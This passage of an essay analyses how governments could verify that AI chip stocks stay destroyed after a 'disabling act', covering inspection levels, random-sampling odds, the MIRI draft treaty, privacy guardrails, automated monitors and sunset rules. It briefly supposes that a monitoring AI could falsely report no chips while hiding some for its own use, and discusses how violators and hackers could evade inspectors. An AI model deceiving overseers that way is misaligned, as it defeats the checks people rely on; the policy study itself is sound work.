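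The draft has a serious weakness, because every such inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its own council vote to stop it.

The last level is permanent general monitoring. Governments would watch everyone's electricity use, internet traffic and purchases, and at the extreme would use something like Bostrom's wearable cameras. They could find much smaller stocks this way. But even intensive monitoring of a few companies is hard to do well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an auditing scheme whose highest level combines surprise visits, destructive tests of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, and reports that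 the scheme's designers don't consider that level feasible yet.

| Check | Duration | Coverage | What it learns about people | Access it compels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One count | Months | Large data centres and chip buyers | Very little | Sales records and entry to industrial buildings |
| Count and production watch | Years, with a possible end date | The same, then chip plants and their suppliers | Little, except about plant employees | A permanent presence in a few factories |
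| These plus inspections on evidence | Years, with a possible end date | Any place that evidence points to | Something about suspects and their colleagues | Short-notice entry to suspected sites |
| General monitoring | No natural end | Everyone | Potentially almost everything | Homes, messages and accounts |

The ten-year example from earlier shows roughly how much each step reduces the risk of missing a stock or an attempt. With only a count, that risk was about 42%, and a watch that caught nine attempts in ten lowered it to 7%. If inspections prompted by evidence catch half of what would otherwise be missed, the risk falls to about 4%. If general monitoring catches 99% of attempts and 90% of surviving stocks, the risk is a little under 1%.

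Someone who could accept a 10% risk over ten years would therefore stop at the production watch, and someone who insisted on 5% would add the inspections. Only a much stricter standard would require general monitoring. Anyone who adopted that standard would have to be confident that the monitoring itself had less than a 3% chance of causing something as bad as what it prevented, which seems hard to believe of a system that watches everybody.

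### What random inspections can show

Inspectors could also visit sites at random, without waiting for evidence. If a share s of all sites is in breach and they visit n of them, the chance of finding at least one breach is about

1 − (1 − s)^n

If 1% of sites are in breach, about 300 visits give a 95% chance of finding one, whether there are 30,000 sites or three million. But if only one site is in breach, the chance of finding it is the share of sites that inspectors visit. With 30,000 sites, they would have to visit 28,500 for a 95% chance.

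| Sites in breach, out of 30,000 | Random visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 300 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 880 |
| 10 | about 7,800 |
| 1 | 28,500 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are correct only if inspectors recognise every breach they see. If inspectors recognise a breach only 80% of the time and just one site is in breach, visiting every site once still leaves a 20% chance of missing it. The site in breach must also be on the list. A secret data centre disguised as a cold-storage warehouse wouldn't be among the 30,000 known data centres, so inspectors could visit them all without finding it.

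Random visits can deter widespread cheating, though they can't show that nobody is cheating. With 300 visits a year, the owner of one illegal site on the list has only a 1% chance of a visit each year, which might not worry them much. But somebody who spreads chips over 100 such sites has a 63% chance of losing at least one in the first year. Random inspections therefore work best against dispersed projects, which satellites are worst at finding.

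Sampling chips is much more efficient than sampling buildings, because a dangerous project needs many chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a world with 2.5 billion chips, where a violator needs between 10,000 and 100,000. Inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching a violation if they examined between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. For comparison, the paper estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its inventories and checks 25,000 seals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that random audits of a chip register would probably catch anyone diverting enough chips for frontier training.

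Inspectors may be able to check chips without travelling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes picking serial numbers at random and requiring the owners to send those chips to an inspection centre at short notice. Owners already send chips back and forth for replacement, so this would add little to their shipping. The inspectors would learn hardly anything about the buildings the chips came from.

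After a disabling act, inspectors could ask owners to produce the remains of their chips. Suppose 10,000 chips out of 32 million survived (counting each H100-equivalent as one chip). A random sample of about 7,400 serial numbers from the manufacturers' lists would have a 90% chance of including at least one survivor, whose owner couldn't produce a melted chip. But some honest owners would be unable to produce remains either. If 2% of the destroyed chips had gone to a landfill or crumbled to dust, the sample would include about 150 missing chips, of which only two or three would be hidden. Investigators could follow up 150 cases, but a government hiding chips could give the same explanations as honest owners. The sample would also miss any chip that never appeared in the manufacturers' records.

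### A demanding benchmark

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would require much more than a limit of 10,000. It bans anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would break the rule by accident. The draft also requires approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and bans those above 10^24. On fairly optimistic assumptions about their speed, 16 H100s would take a week to reach the first threshold and two years to reach the second.

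Scher and colleagues admit that enforcing this limit would be hard. Satellites can't pick out clusters that small, so governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and owners reporting their chips. Governments would also update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

Instead of registering everything within 120 days, governments could start with the largest clusters. Owners of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have ten days to declare them and bring them under monitoring, owners of more than 10,000 would have another 30 days, and smaller clusters would follow. This matches the order in which intelligence agencies could check the declarations. But it also gives owners of small clusters weeks of warning in which to hide them, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A surprise disabling act wouldn't give them that time.

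Much of the draft's monitoring exists because the draft lets people keep their chips. Inspectors have to check that data centres are running existing AI models, not training new ones, so they need continuous access, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Destroying the chips would make nearly all of this unnecessary. It would also give more warning of cheating, since a government would have to rebuild an industry before it could train anything. Scher and colleagues considered this and decided that the longer warning wasn't clearly worth giving up every AI chip. Somebody who cares more about avoiding surveillance than about keeping AI services could reasonably choose to destroy the chips.

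Destroying the large clusters would also make small secret sites less useful for cheating. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that cheats under an agreement would test forbidden methods on a few hidden chips and then try to run the large training on monitored clusters, which have far more computing power. It proposes that inspectors check the training code for unfamiliar methods, using automated review to protect companies' secrets. Without large clusters, the cheats would have nowhere to do the large run.

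The draft bans some AI research and has governments interview researchers and track where they work, because better algorithms can make up for missing chips. These are its most personal measures, and governments would still be tempted to use them after a disabling act. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A researcher who had to explain every job change to a foreign inspector would feel under surveillance, even though watching 5,000 people isn't mass surveillance.

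They concede that authoritarian governments could misuse the tracking of researchers and the centralisation of chips. Their main answer is that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power. That is a good argument for their treaty over an unrestricted race, but it doesn't help much in choosing between their treaty and a narrower check, because both are meant to prevent the race.

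### Guardrails against abuse

Baker and colleagues propose several limits on what inspectors can do and learn. The simplest is to check only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for months. Checking smaller-scale computing would intrude on smaller businesses and eventually on home computers. It would also require more precise methods, since random sampling can't easily distinguish a small violation from an error.

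The check would also limit what information leaves the building. Inspectors could run their tests on a computer that both sides have secured, and take away only the word "pass" or "fail". Both sides would examine the design of any monitoring device, take apart a random sample to make sure nothing had been added, and physically restrict how much data the devices could send. Otherwise a government might reasonably suspect that a rival's power meter was also a listening device.

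Informants would report privately, and only about violations of the agreement. Interviewers would keep to an agreed list of questions. Baker and colleagues note that reliable lie detectors would make interviews much more informative, but they don't recommend developing them, because governments could use them for so much else. A machine that could reliably tell whether a defence minister was hiding chips would be as useful as a great many inspections, but governments could also use it to find dissidents.

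Baker and colleagues are also wary of any system that can be used to punish as well as detect. If inspectors can switch off a country's computers remotely, they could do it for reasons unrelated to AI. The paper therefore suggests that several parties should have to approve any such action.

Most of these guardrails would suit a check after a disabling act, and some would be easier to apply. With no permitted AI data centres, there would be no trade secrets in training code to protect. The greater danger would be in the search for hidden sites, where a government could use a supposed tip about chips as an excuse to raid a newspaper. Requiring an unfriendly government to agree that the tip was credible would make that harder. The MIRI draft also caps these inspections at 20 per country per year. Twenty random visits would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding one hidden site among 30,000,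 but a 50% chance if intelligence narrowed the search to 40 buildings. Inspectors would therefore need good evidence before using a visit, and the cap would limit how many people they could disturb without it.

### Who does the checking

The AI that carried out the act could do the check, or a more limited AI could report only whether each building contains more than the permitted number of AI chips. If it reported once a month, nobody could learn more than twelve yes-or-no answers a year about any building. Scher and Thiergart think an AI trusted by several governments could verify complicated facts without revealing anything else, but they say this depends on favourable progress in AI.

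A one-word answer protects privacy only as long as nobody can change the question. The AI would still need access to enough data to answer it, and whoever controlled the AI could instead ask which buildings were hosting opposition meetings. A one-word answer is also hard to challenge. A government implicated by the answer couldn't examine the evidence, and neither could its rivals, even though they might be about to bomb it.

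If the AI checked 30,000 sites every month and was wrong once in a thousand checks, it would also wrongly accuse about 360 sites a year. A "yes" should therefore only prompt a human inspection, and the AI would have to be considerably more accurate before inspectors could keep up. Even then, an AI that was hiding chips for its own use could falsely answer "no".

A device could also stay behind and act only on forbidden hardware. The monitoring devices that engineers are designing now wouldn't do this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one that would record the data going in and out of a known AI cluster, but explicitly excludes undeclared chips. Manufacturers could instead build locks into new chips that would stop the chips working unless they regularly received permission. The locks would cover a smuggled chip wherever it went, but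 not older chips that had survived the act. The locks might also be insecure, since Baker and colleagues report that 55 vulnerabilities came to light in 2024 in comparable security features from Intel and AMD.

A device that looked for chips by itself would be closer to gwern's picture of machines that keep burning GPUs. Two commenters on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, disagreed about whether an automatic monitor could be safe from hackers. One argued that engineers can already build systems that are effectively impossible to hack, if their code can't change, they can't run outside programs, they take very few inputs, and several separate computers vote on each decision. The other replied that a monitor for rogue AI would have to process many kinds of input and accept frequent updates, which would make it hackable.

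They may both be right, because they were describing different devices. A device that looked only for one physical feature, such as stacked memory beside a large processor, could be simple and unchangeable, but chip designers would then try to do without that feature. A device that accepted updates could keep up with their changes, but whoever controlled the updates could also redirect it, perhaps at a rival's military computers. A fixed device with an expiry date seems much safer, although it would gradually become less effective.

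Human inspectors are slower and more expensive, and a government can refuse to let them in, as Iran has. But they could start now, and Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors can also show other people what they found and explain how they found it. If they abuse their powers, governments can stop paying them, which matters a great deal for a check that is supposed to end.

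Under the MIRI draft, a technical body does the routine work, and the United States and China also each run their own checks. The body must share everything it learns with both. Other countries would mostly have to trust the two rivals to expose each other, and the rivals probably would. But they might be less willing to expose their own allies, and a smaller country might not want both of them looking through its records.

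### One actor or many

Critch argues that humanity should try to make a pivotal change without relying on a pivotal act by any one institution. A laboratory that planned to burn everyone else's GPUs would frighten its rivals, who would hurry to act first. It would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its own managers might wonder what else those people would do. If several governments and companies each made part of the change, they could proceed gradually and cause less alarm. Critch claims only that trying this would be safer and more practical, not that it would succeed.

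His example is an "AI immune system", in which the world's computers become much more secure and a network of devices in many countries uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Different institutions design the devices, build them and install them in their own jurisdictions.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking how the "world global dictatorship" that would run the devices would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, and that a proposal can sound less scary just because it is vague.

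This objection to the example is fair, because a network that can recognise a rogue AI on any computer in the world requires general monitoring, however many institutions own the parts. The objection is weaker against sharing the work of a narrower check. A production watch doesn't involve every computer, and the companies it has to cover are in a handful of countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. Inspecting their factories wouldn't require a world government, but it would still require a way to deal with a country that expelled the inspectors.

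Sharing a check among countries can make it more or less reliable, depending on how they divide the work. Suppose five countries each watch a different stage of chip-making, every stage is essential to the check, and each country has a 2% chance per year of giving up. The chance that at least one gives up within ten years is 64%. If all five instead watch the same stage, and each would independently notice 60% of violations, together they would notice 99%, and monitoring would continue if one or two left. Critch's approach therefore works best when the countries duplicate each other's work, though that costs more and gives more governments access to the same factories.

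### When the limit has to fall

A limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents might be safe on the day of the act but far too high a few years later, because better methods let people do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues use a threefold improvement each year. If AI research slowed sharply after the act, the rate might be closer to the 1.17-fold rate from the earlier discussion of rebuilding. The next table shows how many H100-equivalents could later do what 10,000 could do at the start.

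| Years after the act | Methods improve threefold a year | Methods improve 1.17-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 370 | 6,200 |
| 6 | 14 | 3,900 |
| 10 | less than 1 | 2,100 |

At the slower rate, inspectors could allow for the change by looking for stocks of about 2,000 chips from the start. At the faster rate, a mandate to prevent "any dangerous stock of chips" would begin with a thousand or so large data centres, extend to tens of thousands of small ones within a few years, and reach people's homes within ten, an expansion nobody would have voted for. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked. They give this as one of several reasons for restricting research.

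One answer is for the mandate to use a number instead of the word "dangerous", and to set a floor that inspectors can't go below without a new treaty. If the floor were 1,000 H100-equivalents and researchers found a way to build a dangerous AI with 100, the check would no longer be adequate. Governments would then have to decide openly whether to restrict research, search smaller buildings or accept the risk. A floor would be dangerous if the discovery came suddenly and governments took years to decide. The MIRI draft has a useful emergency rule under which the head of the technical body can tighten the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council agrees to keep it.

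The draft has no end date. It provides for a review conference every three years and suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a long record of success and broadly agree that their methods work. But the Council can amend the agreement only by consensus, so the restrictions would stay if the United States wanted to lift them and China didn't. A country can leave with a year's notice, but it has to give up its large AI clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and the others may still attack it if they think it is building superintelligence.

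The mandate could instead expire after, say, ten years unless governments renewed it. That would let one stubborn government end the check too early, rather than keep it going too long as the MIRI draft allows. Which mistake is worse depends on how likely a secret project is by then and how much power the inspectors have acquired.

The two defaults could also apply to different powers. Monitoring a few chip plants reveals little about people's private lives and could run for ten years at a time. The power to enter any suspected building could lapse every three years unless governments voted to renew it, after seeing how many inspections had found chips and how many had not. If inspectors had used all their visits and never found a chip, some governments would say that the deterrent was working and others that there was nothing left to find, but the vote would at least require them to debate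 it.

Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can indefinitely stop people from reaching a given level of AI capability, because chips and methods keep improving. They expect the world to need defences eventually, and see verification as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare for them before they spread. They are writing about a world that still makes chips, and a disabling act could greatly slow the improvement. Still, a ten-year check would be much easier to end if people had used that time to prepare for what comes after.
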